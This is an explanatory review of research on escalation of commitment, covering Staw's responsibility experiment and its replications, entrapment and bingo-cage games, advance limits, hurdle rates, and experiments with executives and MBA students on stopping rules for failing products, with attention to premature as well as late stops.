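# Interventions That Reduce Escalation of Commitment in Organizations

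## What escalation of commitment is and how remedies are tested

Escalation of commitment means choosing to continue or increase investment in a course of action after clear evidence that it is failing. Psychologists and management scholars have studied it since the 1970s, mostly in experiments where students or online volunteers play managers, and sometimes by following real decisions in companies, banks and government agencies. Researchers also look for de-escalation tactics, procedures meant to get people to stop or scale back a failing course of action sooner. For example, a manager might set a spending limit before work begins, or a company might hand a troubled project to someone who had no part in launching it.

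Escalation of commitment builds on the economic concept of a sunk cost, which is money, time or effort already spent that no later decision can recover. *Of Sinking and Escalating* (Gely, 1998) gives the example of a car owner who pays for another repair because she has already paid for so many. She cannot recover that money whether she fixes the car or scraps it, so it is no reason to do either. She should instead weigh the price of the next repair against how much more driving it would give her. Gely adds that the owner must have a real choice. Someone who keeps paying for repairs because she cannot afford another car is not escalating. Escalation also requires a first commitment, then discouraging news, then a second decision about whether to continue.

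As an organizational case, Gely retells the history of the Shoreham nuclear power plant, which the Long Island Lighting Company built in New York State, with an invented chief executive. The company expected to finish in four years for about $70 million. Before the public hearings it replaced that plan with one projected to cost more than $250 million, and it had spent over $80 million by the time it had a construction permit. Seven years in, after mishaps, protests and regulatory changes, the cost had passed $2.5 billion and the chief executive had to decide whether to continue. Gely asks whether it should matter to him that the plant is 70% or 90% complete. It should, but only because a nearly finished plant costs less to finish, not because of the billions already spent.

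Both decision makers and experimenters find it hard to separate those two considerations. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked American college students to imagine running an airline company that had put $10 million into a plane invisible to radar. When the project is 90% complete, a rival brings out a faster, cheaper plane. Of 48 students, 41 would still spend the last tenth of the budget. When other students read that the company had spent nothing so far and could put $1 million into such a plane, only 10 of 60 said yes, and the count was the same when the price was $10 million. The difference is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of past spending, because only the first group could get a finished $10 million plane for a tenth of its price.

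In a field study, Arkes and Blumer randomly charged the first 60 people who bought season tickets at a university theatre either the full $15 or a price reduced by $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. By the second half of the season, the groups no longer differed significantly. *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) reports similar results with real stakes. People worked to earn a lottery ticket and could then swap it for one that was plainly better, but 23% kept the worse one. About a third of that reluctance came from the ordinary tendency to overvalue what one owns. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* covers 20 experiments and reports a large average effect, which was even larger when the imaginary project involved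 information technology.

### Staw's experiment and the remedies it suggested

Sunk costs are one possible reason people escalate. Barry Staw, an organizational psychologist, drew attention to another, which is that they made the first decision themselves. His *Knee-deep in the big muddy* circulated as a University of Illinois working paper in 1974 and was published as a journal article in 1976. Researchers still use the task he devised for it.

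Staw had 240 undergraduates play a financial officer at an imaginary company with falling earnings. The company had two divisions, consumer products and industrial products, and $10 million to give to one of them. Some students chose the division themselves and briefly wrote down why. The others read that a different financial officer had already chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results. In the good-results version, the chosen division had returned to profit while the other kept declining, and in the bad-results version the opposite had happened. Each student then divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Staw measured how much went to the division that had received the first $10 million.

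*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) restates his results as effect sizes (d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers). Students who had made the first choice gave that division more money than students who had inherited it (d = 0.49). Contrary to common sense, students who saw bad results also gave it more than students who saw good ones (d = 0.55). The two factors interacted, so their joint effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects (F(1,235) = 5.56, p = .019). Students who had picked a division themselves and watched it fail gave the most.

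People invest more in a failing option they chose themselves than in one they inherited, a pattern called the responsibility effect. The usual explanation is self-justification, in which people put in more money to postpone admitting that their first decision was a mistake.

Most later remedies follow almost directly from that finding. If people persist because they made the first decision, somebody else could make the second. Or the decision-maker could write down a stopping rule, a threshold at which the project is to end or change, while there is still no loss to defend. An organization could lead people to expect that they will have to justify their reasoning more than the result, which is called process accountability, though a later attempt to replicate its success failed. It could also schedule reviews at which somebody has to decide afresh that the project should continue. All of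 these tactics had some logic behind them before anyone had tested them, but that logic depends on the original effect being real.

### How the responsibility effect has fared

For decades nobody published a close replication of Staw's experiment, and looser variants had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) list several in *Escalation of Commitment Is Independent of Numeracy and Cognitive Reflection*. One study found escalation in simulated managerial decisions, another found none in a marketing setting, and a third found it among German participants but not Chinese ones.

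Dhanda and colleagues ran the most informative test so far. They preregistered it, publicly fixing the plan before collecting data, and gave Staw's materials to 400 American adults recruited online. Participants gave the originally favoured division the following average amounts out of $20 million.

| | Made the first choice | Inherited it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good results | $11.49 million | $9.02 million | $2.47 million |
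| Bad results | $8.41 million | $6.99 million | $1.42 million |

Responsibility raised investment by nearly as much as in 1976 (d = 0.41, 95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.60), but the rest of Staw's pattern did not replicate. Bad results lowered investment, whereas Staw had found that they raised it, and the interaction was not significant (p = .273). Responsible people who saw bad results gave the failing division $8.41 million, well under half of the money. They were moving money away from it, but they still gave it $1.42 million more than people who had inherited it. Even that gap is uncertain, because Dhanda and colleagues do not include it among the four significant differences they list between pairs of conditions.

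Białek and colleagues found less evidence of escalation. Their 365 Polish-speaking participants, most of them under 27, invested more in whichever division was doing well, and it made no difference who had chosen it (F(1,357) = 0.05, p = .828). They calculated that their sample had a good chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.26, so it should have detected one of 0.41. Staw's responsible students wrote a short justification of their first choice, but Białek and colleagues dropped this step because writing also improves memory for the material. That is a fair point about experimental control, but if self-justification drives the effect, writing a justification may be a good part of what commits people, and leaving it out could weaken the treatment. The two replications also differ in language, age and recruitment, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

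Researchers even disagree about what Staw found. Białek and colleagues, whose Polish participants gave more money to the successful division, describe this result as consistent with Staw's. But Dhanda and colleagues, like Arkes and Blumer, report that Staw's students, when responsible for the original choice, put more money into an option that had failed than into one that had succeeded. If so, none of the Polish study's findings match Staw's.

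In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, the economists Martens and Orzen (2021) varied whether people had made the first investment, whether the news about it was good or bad, and whether the news came with a financial gain or loss. People reacted differently to bad news when it meant losing money and they had been responsible for the investment. This partly supports Staw's idea, but under narrower conditions than he proposed. In an older experiment with 257 undergraduates, *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but neither was necessary. A tactic that removes responsibility may therefore leave much of the escalation in place.

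The broadest evidence comes from *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis, or statistical pooling of many studies, covering some 35 years of research on what makes people escalate. According to *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023), the meta-analysis found that personal responsibility increases escalation, and that people's liking for the option they first chose has a small effect of its own, too small to explain all of the responsibility effect. Sleesman and colleagues also compared experiments in which participants made the first decision with experiments that merely told participants they had made it. They found no difference in escalation, although real decisions should produce more of it if responsibility is what matters.

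Pooled averages from published work tend to overstate the effect because failed experiments are harder to publish, so the preregistered estimate is probably the better guide to its size. The evidence supports a modest responsibility effect that does not appear every time. Neither close replication supported the stronger claim that responsible people respond to failure by investing more. In the table above, responsibility also raised investment after good results at least as much as after bad ones, which matters for designing remedies.

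### Late stops and false stops

If that is right, removing responsibility will also affect successful projects. In the figures from Dhanda and colleagues, when the decision passes from the person who made the original choice to someone who inherited it, a division that is doing badly receives $1.42 million less and one that is doing well receives $2.47 million less. The difference between those two reductions could easily be due to chance, but nothing in the data suggests that the newcomer is cautious only about failing divisions.

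A late stop ends a failing project too late, and a false stop ends a sound project that should have continued. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester's *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* makes the same distinction in new product development, between persisting with failing projects and abandoning promising ones prematurely. Research on escalation has mostly studied late stops. Staw's task is also badly suited to telling the two errors apart. Five years of past earnings do not show what the next dollar would earn in either division, and a struggling division may be the better investment. Experimenters can see that one group invested more than another, but not which group was closer to the right amount.

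A card game with known odds avoids this problem. In the second experiment of *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, 49 people at a German university played 150 rounds of simplified poker against a computer for real money. Each round began with 150 points. A first bet of 50 points turned over a card. The player could then fold and keep the remaining 100 points, or bet them on the last card, which returned 300 points for a win and nothing for a loss. Ignoring occasional ties, betting again returns 300 × (1 − *p*) points on average, where *p* is the chance of losing, so it is better than folding whenever *p* is below two thirds. The player made the first bet in some rounds, and a computer adviser made it in others, either at random or by following the odds.

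The players folded too often when the odds favoured going on and bet too often when the odds were against it. They were more likely to bet again, with good or bad cards, if they had made the first bet themselves, even after accounting for how much they had initially liked the hand. This lost them money on bad hands but made them less likely to fold good ones too soon. They were also more willing to back their own first bets than those of the adviser who followed the odds, although they knew how the adviser worked. The bias was therefore present in this setting, but a tactic that only removed it would have made the players do worse on good hands.

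An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an organization has 100 failing projects and 100 sound ones, and that without any intervention its managers continue 80 of the failing projects and 90 of the sound ones. Under tactic A, which is severe, they continue 50 failing projects and 60 sound ones. Under tactic B, they continue 60 failing projects and 85 sound ones. Suppose also that each failing project that continues counts as a late stop and costs $2 million, while each sound project that is stopped counts as a false stop and costs $3 million.

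| | No tactic | Tactic A | Tactic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late stops | 80 | 50 | 60 |
| False stops | 10 | 40 | 15 |
| Total cost of errors | 190 | 220 | 165 |
| Change from no tactic | – | loses 30 | gains 25 |

Tactic A prevents 30 late stops, which saves 60, but it adds 30 false stops, which cost 90, for a net loss of 30. Tactic B prevents only 20 late stops, which saves 40, but it adds just five false stops, which cost 15, for a net gain of 25. In an experiment that used only failing projects, false stops could not occur. A would cut continuation by 30 percentage points and B by 20, so researchers would recommend A even though B is better.

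The ranking of the tactics depends on how harmful each error is. Tactic A breaks even if a late stop and a false stop are equally harmful, and it overtakes B only when a late stop is more than two and a half times as harmful, as it can be where continuing a project would injure people. Tactic B is worth having until a false stop is four times as harmful as a late one. The mix of projects also matters, because a severe tactic can help an organization whose projects mostly fail and harm one whose projects mostly succeed. With the original harm values and the same rates of continuation, A would break even in a portfolio of 120 failing projects and 80 sound ones, and it would be worthwhile if a larger share were failing.

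A laboratory test of a remedy needs both failing and sound projects, with people randomly assigned to work with or without the remedy. Researchers can then count how often people cancel sound projects by mistake, as well as how often they continue failing ones. Mistaken cancellations are much harder to count outside the laboratory. A failing project that continues leaves losses in the accounts, but a cancelled sound project has no later results to examine. Field researchers therefore have to estimate mistaken cancellations indirectly, from what happened to similar projects that survived or to the same idea when others pursued it.

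## Limits set before the first loss: waiting games and spending budgets

Agreeing on a limit before work begins is perhaps the simplest de-escalation tactic, and psychologists were testing it in the 1970s. They used games in which players lose money while they wait for a prize. Players often keep paying because they feel they have put in too much to leave with nothing, a pattern psychologists call entrapment.

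Rubin and Brockner (1975), in *Factors affecting entrapment in waiting situations*, offered 72 undergraduates a large cash jackpot for solving a series of crossword clues. The jackpot shrank as time passed. Some words were so hard that the students needed a crossword dictionary, but they had to wait in line for it and it never came. A student could see each minute in line as a cost, because the prize was shrinking, or as progress, because the dictionary seemed to be getting closer.

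Rubin and Brockner found that entrapment was high overall, and higher still when the jackpot shrank slowly, when students had no chart showing how much it had shrunk, and when they believed they were first in line rather than third. Waiting longer at the front of a line may be reasonable, since the wait is more likely to be short. The chart is more useful for finding remedies, because it made the cost of waiting easier to see without changing the prize or the wait.

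### The counter game

Brockner, Shaw and Rubin (1979) replaced the dictionary with an electronic counter. Hoelzl and Loewenstein (2005) describe the rules in *Wearing out your shoes to prevent someone else from stepping into them*. Each player started with $4 and paid one cent per tick as the counter climbed from 1 towards 500. The player would win a $2 jackpot when the counter reached a randomly chosen number. After every 20 ticks, the player could continue, or quit and keep what was left of the $4.

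The 1979 experiment varied whether players set their limit publicly or privately, and whether they had to actively choose to keep paying or the payments continued automatically until they stepped in. An organization could vary both conditions too. *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement* (Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen, 2007) lists both among the conditions that affect escalation.

Judging a limit in this game by how little money people spend can be misleading, as the arithmetic shows. If the winning number is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 500, a player who sticks to a limit can expect the following results.

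| Limit | Chance of winning the $2 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | 50 cents |
| $2 | 40% | 80 cents |
| $3 | 60% | 90 cents |
| $4 (all the money) | 80% | 80 cents |

The best choice is not to play. The first tick costs one cent and buys a 1-in-500 chance of $2, which is worth 0.4 cents. But each tick without a win rules out a number, so the next tick is worth slightly more. After 300 ticks, 200 numbers remain and a tick is worth the one cent it costs. A player who has lost $3 would gain about 25 cents on average by spending the last dollar. A $1 limit therefore saves money compared with playing to the end, but a $3 limit is worse than no limit because it makes people quit just as continuing becomes worthwhile.

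The evidence on active choices is mixed. Rubin, Brockner and colleagues (1980) reported two experiments in *Factors Affecting Entry into Psychological Traps*, including one in which players paid for each tick of a counter. In the second experiment, but not the first, people became more entrapped when they continued passively than when they had to choose to continue.

If active choices do make people stop sooner, part of the reason may be that they give people more opportunities to quit. *Over and Under Commitment to a Course of Action* (Cohen and Erev, 2021) illustrates this with a model of a person who means to quit after some number of failures but keeps changing her mind about the number. Her limit averages ten, so if she fixes it once, she stops after ten failures on average. If she reconsiders after every failure, she quits the first time her current limit is low enough, which happens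 after 6.54 failures on average, even though her judgement hasn't improved. The best stopping point in this example is nine, so the repeated choices turn a slightly late stop into an early one. Review points in real projects also create repeated opportunities to quit, and could also make people stop too early.

In a 1982 study whose summary is reproduced in the essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, Brockner and colleagues gave some players a chart that drew attention to the costs of investing. Players who received it before they began became less entrapped than players without one, but it made no difference to players who received it after investing a considerable part of their money. The researchers concluded that economic considerations matter more early on and saving face matters more later. This supports setting a limit before the first loss, although the study tested a chart and not a limit.

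### When a budget stops people too soon

Researchers originally treated the counter game as evidence that people can't stop. Heath (1995), in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*, argued that some of these results showed the opposite, because a player's chances improve with every tick and quitting partway can be a mistake. On his account, people set a mental budget for a project, track their spending against it, and quit when the total passes the budget, even if the next dollar would pay for itself. They escalate when they have set no budget or when the costs are hard to track. According to *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, participants in Heath's experiments who followed a budget earned $4.84, compared with $7.35 for those who kept investing.

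Hoelzl and Loewenstein tested the idea with a bingo cage. After a practice phase, the cage held 80 balls, including one red ball that paid $7. Each draw cost ten cents, and drawn balls were not put back. Players paid for draws from $5 they had just earned by filling in a questionnaire, which was enough for 50 draws.

A player has drawn 20 brown balls and used up her mental budget of $2. There are 60 balls left and she can afford 30 more draws, so she has an even chance of winning. In an invented version of the game, she has seen and spent the same, but a coin toss decided whether the cage would contain a red ball at all. The 20 brown balls have then lowered the chance that there is a red ball from 50% to about 43%.

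| If she plays the remaining 30 draws | Red ball certainly in the cage | Coin toss decided |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 50% | 21% |
| Average winnings | $3.50 | $1.50 |
| Average cost of the draws | $2.28 | $2.69 |
| Result compared with quitting | gains $1.22 | loses $1.19 |

If she follows the budget, she quits in both cases. That is a false stop in the first case, but it prevents a late stop in the second. Every brown ball brings her closer to a prize that is certainly there, but when the prize may not exist, every brown ball is also a reason to doubt that it does, like another minute in line for a dictionary that never comes. A spending limit cannot distinguish the two cases because the amount spent is the same in both.

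People did quit the real game early. Of 84 first players, 17 won during practice. Of the other 67, 33 quit before risking any of their own money, 17 quit later, ten won, and seven played until their money ran out. Ordinary dislike of risk could explain refusing to start, since the game was worth only about 91 cents more than keeping the $5. It doesn't explain as well why someone would accept the early draws, which are the worst value, and then turn down the better ones. Nobody quit after the 21st decision, by which time players had lost $2. Hoelzl and Loewenstein suggest that people may have set a $2 budget, the difference between the $7 prize and their $5, but the evidence is weak because so few people were still playing by then.

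Players stayed longer when they knew that they would find out what would have happened if they had continued, or that a second player would inherit their cage as they left it. With neither condition, 12 of 16 players quit at the first opportunity, compared with 21 of 51 when at least one applied. Staying longer was the better choice in this game. In a failing project, the same fear of watching somebody else succeed with it could make managers stop too late, which could be a problem for organizations that hand troubled projects to new managers.

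Other experiments have also found that people quit early. In one by Zikmund-Fisher (2004), which Cohen and Erev describe, participants paid a small amount for each draw from an urn of 100 balls. There was an 85% chance that the urn held 25 winning balls and a 15% chance that it held none. The best plan was to give up at the tenth draw, but 75% of participants had quit by the sixth. A tactic that makes everyone quit sooner would therefore have made most of them do worse. The result doesn't prove that earlier spending made them quit, since a run of losing balls is discouraging in itself.

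### Deciding in advance or along the way

Cohen and Erev's own experiments come closer to a fair test of advance limits, because they measure both kinds of error. In each of 30 rounds, participants faced a new urn of 20 balls. Half the time all 20 were white, and half the time five were red. A red ball added 30 points and ended the round, while a white ball subtracted one point. Each ball went back into the urn after the draw, and participants could draw up to 16 times per round.

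The best rule is to quit after seven white balls. After six, the chance that the urn contains any red balls has fallen from 50% to 15%, so the next draw has a 3.8% chance of success, just enough to justify its cost. After seven, the next draw's chance of success is 2.9%, which is not quite enough.

In a second version, the average loss per white ball was the same, but a white ball usually earned one point and one time in a hundred lost 199. In one study participants decided after each draw whether to continue, and in another they had to commit to a number of draws before the round began.

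| | Stopped too early | Stopped too late | Average stopping point (best: 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White balls always cost, decided along the way | 61% | 33% | 6.6 |
| White balls always cost, limit set in advance | 47% | 47% | 7.9 |
| White balls usually pay, decided along the way | 26% | 67% | 10.2 |
| White balls usually pay, limit set in advance | 37% | 59% | 9.3 |

Setting a limit in advance changed the direction of people's mistakes but did not make them more accurate. They missed the best stopping point in well over 90% of rounds with or without a limit. When drawing was steadily unpleasant, an advance limit made people less likely to give up too soon but more likely to go on too long. When drawing was usually pleasant, it had the opposite effect.

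The table's figures for deciding in advance and deciding along the way come from separate studies, so Cohen and Erev ran a third study to compare the two directly, with payoffs that made six draws the best limit. The pattern was the same, and the benefit in the pleasant version was larger. Late stops fell from 72% to 53%, and the average stopping point fell from 10.8 to 8.0. An advance limit looks most useful for work that seems to go well from week to week but carries a small risk of a very large loss. When work is visibly expensive from the start, people may already be too quick to quit.

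These participants couldn't change their minds once a round had begun. A manager who sets a spending limit can usually ask for more money after reaching it, so in an organization it also matters whether people will respect the limit.

### Whose limit, and a limit on what

People may be more likely to respect a limit they choose themselves. Cheng and colleagues tested this in *The effects of hurdle rates on the level of escalation of commitment* (2003). A hurdle rate is the minimum return a project must promise before a company will fund it. Some managers in the study set their own rate, some received one from the organization, and some had none. Managers who set their own rate escalated significantly less. The organization's rate was not effective, which the researchers had not expected. Managers who set their own rate may feel they have to defend it, in which case the urge to justify an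 earlier choice, which usually favours continuing, would favour stopping.

The managers who set their own rates may have escalated less partly because their standard was stricter, and not only because it was their own. They chose rates significantly higher than the average return on the investments they already held. A strict standard can also cause false stops. Suppose a company's investments earn 10% on average and a manager sets a hurdle rate of 15%. She will end a project that would earn 12% from now on, even though the money would earn less elsewhere.

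*Hurdle Rate and Adverse Selection on Escalation of Commitment* describes a later test with 135 junior managers under adverse selection, in which a manager knows things about a project that the company does not. Managers who set their own hurdle rates were again more likely to drop an unfavourable project than managers whose rates were imposed. The finding does not show how many good projects the same managers would have dropped. Experiments with executives have since compared self-set and imposed rules more closely.

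Telling other people about a limit is a second way to strengthen it. Later researchers credit this with making people less willing to escalate, presumably because it is embarrassing to break a promise that others have heard. But the audience seems to matter. In another part of the 1982 study that *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* reproduces, players who worried a lot about how they appeared to others became less entrapped than other players when their audience consisted of "experts in decision making". They became more entrapped than the others when the audience merely wanted to observe the procedure. This happened only if the audience appeared late in the game. Announcing a limit to people who admire persistence may do little to help a manager keep it.

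A hurdle rate has one clear advantage over a spending limit: it depends on what the next investment will earn, not on what has already been spent. But it can go wrong if it covers too short a period, as in the bingo cage game. At the start, a ten-cent draw wins 8.75 cents on average, so a player who required each draw to pay for itself would never begin. Yet the plan to draw up to 50 times returns about 26% more than it costs on average, because later draws are better. With a $2 budget, she would have to quit after 20 draws, even though the remaining draws together return 54% more than they cost. If the red ball might be missing, those same draws return 44% less than they cost. To set a good limit, she needs to estimate the return on everything still to be spent, and revise that estimate when a failure makes the prize less likely.

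## Executives and a failing product: self-set rules, imposed rules and near misses

A manager who launches a product should be well placed to decide in advance when to withdraw it, because she knows the market and the forecasts, but she also has reasons to set a lenient rule. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) tested whether senior executives do better with a rule they set themselves or one imposed by someone else.

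In *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006), executives worked through a business case in which a company's new product was doing badly, and they had to decide whether to keep it on the market. The financial forecasts favoured withdrawing it. All 20 academic experts who saw the figures for this decision chose to withdraw the product, but between 45% and 100% of the executives kept it, depending on the condition.

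In the control group of 41 executives, 27 withdrew the product and 14 (34%) kept it, so an aid that removed the bias completely would have reduced the share keeping it in the other groups to about a third. Boulding and colleagues tested five decision aids, which involved better information, a rule agreed at launch, or a new decision-maker for the second decision. Some executives set the rule themselves, while others had it imposed on them.

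Neither better information nor a self-set rule greatly reduced persistence. An imposed rule and a new decision-maker reduced it most, with the new decision-maker marginally ahead, but no aid brought it down to the control group's level. The lowest rate, 45%, was probably the new decision-maker's and was 11 percentage points above the control group's. Because the control group had only 41 people, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 50%, so it is hard to say how much of the bias remained.

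Even in the control group, a third of the executives kept a product that every expert would have withdrawn. An aid that only undoes the effects of the launch would therefore still leave many late stops. A strictly enforced rule could in principle prevent those too, but the experiment included only a failing product, so it could not measure false stops.

### Why a self-set rule might fail where an imposed one works

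The simplest explanation is that people don't follow their own rules. Biyalogorsky and colleagues report that some executives in the 1997 experiment ignored the stopping rule they had written. Someone who wrote a rule may feel entitled to change it or reinterpret it when the bad figures arrive, which is harder to do with a rule someone else wrote.

A self-set rule can also be too lenient. Suppose an executive expects a product to win 40% of its market and promises to withdraw it if it gets less than 20%. If the product needs 30% to be worth keeping, she can follow her rule and still keep it at 25%, where it loses money. She chose the threshold when she was most hopeful about the product, which may have led her to set it too low.

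Her pay may also give her a reason to continue with the product. *Why Are Bad Products So Hard to Kill?* argues that a bonus for success encourages managers to press on when demand is low, but a reward for withdrawing a product weakens their incentive to make it succeed.

An invented example shows why this is expensive to fix. A manager will receive $100,000 if her product succeeds and nothing if she withdraws it. The product has a 20% chance of success, so continuing is worth $20,000 to her on average. If the company offers her $20,000 to withdraw, success will bring her only $80,000 more than withdrawing, and she has less reason to work for it. To restore the $100,000 difference without tempting her to continue, the company has to pay $125,000 for success and $25,000 for withdrawal. It may prefer to tolerate a few failing products. An imposed rule avoids the problem by taking the decision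 away from the person whose bonus depends on it.

Some companies have tried to change what counts as success. Biyalogorsky and colleagues mention a former chief executive of Eastman Kodak who considered a product team successful when it rightly stopped investing in an idea, and who called one such project "the world's fastest failure".

The 1997 result is the opposite of the earlier finding on hurdle rates, where only self-set rates reduced escalation. Strictness could explain the difference, since the managers who set their own hurdle rates chose demanding ones, while executives who have just approved a launch may choose easy ones. If so, the threshold matters more than who set it. A fair test would impose each executive's self-set rule on another executive. Both would then face the same threshold, so any difference in escalation would come from having set the rule oneself.

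### Early beliefs that bad news does not shift

Biyalogorsky and colleagues used a similar case to find out why people persist. The fictional Quality Valve Company had to decide whether to spend $2.5 million on machinery to make an improved valve for large trucks. An analyst's report gave a range of possible profits and listed the three factors they depended on, with their relative importance: the valve's market share (70%), the main competitor's response (22%) and market growth (8%).

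Two years after the launch, the market had grown faster than expected, but the valve's share of it was much smaller than planned because of a production problem the company could not fix. There was no news about the competitor. The sales and research teams were very happy with the product, but a new forecast showed that continuing was worth substantially less than the guaranteed cash from dropping the valve and selling the equipment. Participants saw both values before they decided, which addresses Heath's complaint that earlier experiments left out the costs and benefits of continuing.

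The researchers recruited 142 people, about two thirds of them MBA students and the rest mid-level managers on an executive MBA course. Some decided whether to launch the valve. They read that a successful launch would probably put them on the fast track to senior management, and those who launched it became its brand manager. The others gave their boss an anonymous opinion of the valve's prospects, spent the next two years on a different project, and then came back to help with the second decision. Everyone had therefore formed a view of the valve, but only some had chosen to launch it.

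The researchers left out 12 people who had decided against launching or whose forecasts suggested they would have. Of the other 130, 68 (52%) kept the valve.

The researchers tested whether early optimism had distorted people's judgement by asking about each part of the forecast before the launch and again after the bad news. Someone's earlier estimate of market share can reasonably affect her later one, because the new figures may not be conclusive, but her general enthusiasm for the valve should not change how she reads them. Yet people who had been more enthusiastic at the start later rated both the market share and the market's growth more favourably, even after the researchers accounted for the new figures and each person's earlier opinion of the same factor.

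People also gave more weight to factors that had turned out better than they expected and less to those that had turned out worse, although nothing in the new information gave them a reason to change the weights. Someone who wants to keep the valve can then treat the growing market as more important and the disappointing market share as less so. Their initial enthusiasm also affected their overall verdict beyond its effect on these separate judgements.

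This is good evidence that early beliefs can survive bad news. Biyalogorsky and colleagues go further and argue that these beliefs, not responsibility for the launch, drove escalation. People who had launched the valve were more likely to keep it, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for people's current beliefs about its prospects (p = .12).

That result does not rule out a separate effect of responsibility. Responsibility multiplied the odds of keeping the valve by about 2.3 before this adjustment and about 2.2 after it. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, but the effect hardly shrank and mainly became less certain. Part of it could also come from the promise of promotion, which only the people who made the launch decision received.

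Another problem is that participants reported their updated beliefs after deciding whether to continue, so some may have adjusted their beliefs to fit the decision. Biyalogorsky and colleagues reply that if responsibility had prompted this kind of justification, the beliefs of responsible participants should have changed differently from everyone else's, and they did not. But participants who were not responsible for the launch could also have justified the decision they had just made.

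If early beliefs are even part of the problem, they help explain how the aids performed in 1997. Better information does little because people interpret it in light of what they already believe. Executives who set their own rule do so with the same optimism that led them to launch, and the rule works only if they later accept that the product has failed it. An imposed rule based on a measured figure, which Biyalogorsky and colleagues recommend, leaves less room for interpretation.

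They also recommend giving the decision to someone with no previous beliefs about the project, which is stricter than choosing someone who didn't approve it. A deputy who helped write the original forecast, for example, may have had no vote but may already be hopeful about the project. In the valve experiment, people who had only given an opinion and then worked elsewhere for two years could still be biased.

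If managers have to stay in charge, the researchers suggest making them write down how they might be wrong. They warn that this may not help much if the original enthusiasm did not come from careful analysis.

### When missing the threshold narrowly keeps a project alive

An imposed rule can also backfire. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, adapted the valve case for 128 MBA students at an American university, who averaged 8.6 years of work experience. Some students launched and managed the valve, while others took over the decision two years later. Half of each group read that the valve's market share must be at least 25%.

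The company had hoped for a 40% market share but got 25.25% in the first year and 23.75% in the second, after a few small competitors cut their prices. The valve was now below the threshold, and the forecasts gave a much stronger reason to withdraw it. Continuing was worth $257,183 on average, compared with $669,466 for cashing out.

Moderately bad news might encourage people to try harder even without a rule, so Liang ran a second study, with 129 students, in which the valve had worse results. The threshold was now 10%, and the valve's share fell from 11% to 9.5%. Continuing was worth only $150,746, while cashing out was worth the same as before. The table gives the percentage of students who kept the valve, excluding those who had decided not to launch it.

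| | With the rule | Without the rule | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **25% threshold, 23.75% share** | | | |
| Launched the valve themselves | 76.7% | 66.7% | 10 |
| New to the project | 68.8% | 35.5% | 33 |
| Everyone | 72.6% | 50.8% | 22 |
| **10% threshold, 9.5% share** | | | |
| Launched the valve themselves | 65% | 60% | 5 |
| New to the project | 56% | 25% | 31 |
| Everyone | 60% | 42.9% | 17 |

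In both studies, the newcomers account for most of the difference. Without a rule, they were much more likely than the original managers to withdraw the valve, as in the 1997 experiment. With a rule, most of that gap disappeared. An organization that combined a rule with a new decision-maker, the two most successful aids from 1997, could therefore do worse than one that only brought in a new decision-maker.

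The rule made no significant difference to people who had launched the valve, but the groups were too small to rule out an effect. In the first study, the difference between the 33-point and 10-point effects could be due to chance.

The second study is weaker evidence. Its overall difference (p < .1) falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance, although the difference among newcomers meets it. Liang also does not account for 27 of the 129 students. Eight decided not to launch, which should leave 121, but the percentages and test results fit a sample of only 94.

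Liang's explanation is that the threshold becomes a goal. When the valve has a 23.75% market share, 40% looks out of reach but 25% looks close, and people tend to try harder as they approach a goal. They may then concentrate on reaching the threshold and forget that the product was supposed to do much better.

The students' ratings fit this account. On a nine-point scale of whether the company's objective was attainable, newcomers with a 25% rule averaged 5.57, compared with 4.53 for newcomers without one. Those with the rule also thought the valve had performed less badly. The original managers' ratings moved in the same direction, but their decisions changed much less.

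A simpler explanation that fits the same ratings is that people infer from a rule what the company considers acceptable. Newcomers had no earlier opinion of the valve, so a threshold of 25% may have been their best clue that a share in the low twenties was only slightly disappointing. On this reading, they drew a misleading conclusion from the rule rather than chasing a goal.

The near miss was misleading because the thresholds were far too low. In the first study, the valve missed the threshold by 1.25 percentage points, but continuing was worth $412,283 less than cashing out. A share of 23.75% rather than 9.5% added only $106,437 to the forecast, so another 1.25 points could hardly have closed the gap. If the valve had reached 26%, it would have met the threshold, but the company should still have withdrawn it.

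Neither study shows that closeness to the threshold mattered. The valve missed by exactly one twentieth of the required share in both studies, and no group saw it miss by a wide margin, so the rule might have had the same effect at any distance. The valve had also passed the test a year earlier, which may have made the latest figure look like a temporary dip.

The test has other limits. The students made hypothetical choices about one invented product. Nobody enforced the rule, and in the first study it did not specify what should happen if the product fell short. The rule in the second study did specify termination, but 60% of the students who read it still continued. Boulding and colleagues had asked their executives to commit to the imposed rule at launch, which may be why it worked better for them. Telling people about a threshold seems to be a much weaker treatment.

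Some of the students may also have understood the figures and decided to gamble. In the first study, the best outcome from continuing was a gain of $3,050,443 and the worst was a loss of $1,643,159. Cashing out was better on average, but a person who likes risk could still prefer to continue.

Liang still recommends stopping rules, along with bringing in experienced newcomers, training them to follow the rules, and showing them what else the company could do with the money. Few companies may be using stopping rules, however. Liang cites research by Sarangee and colleagues (2014) in which no product team reported using one to limit escalation.

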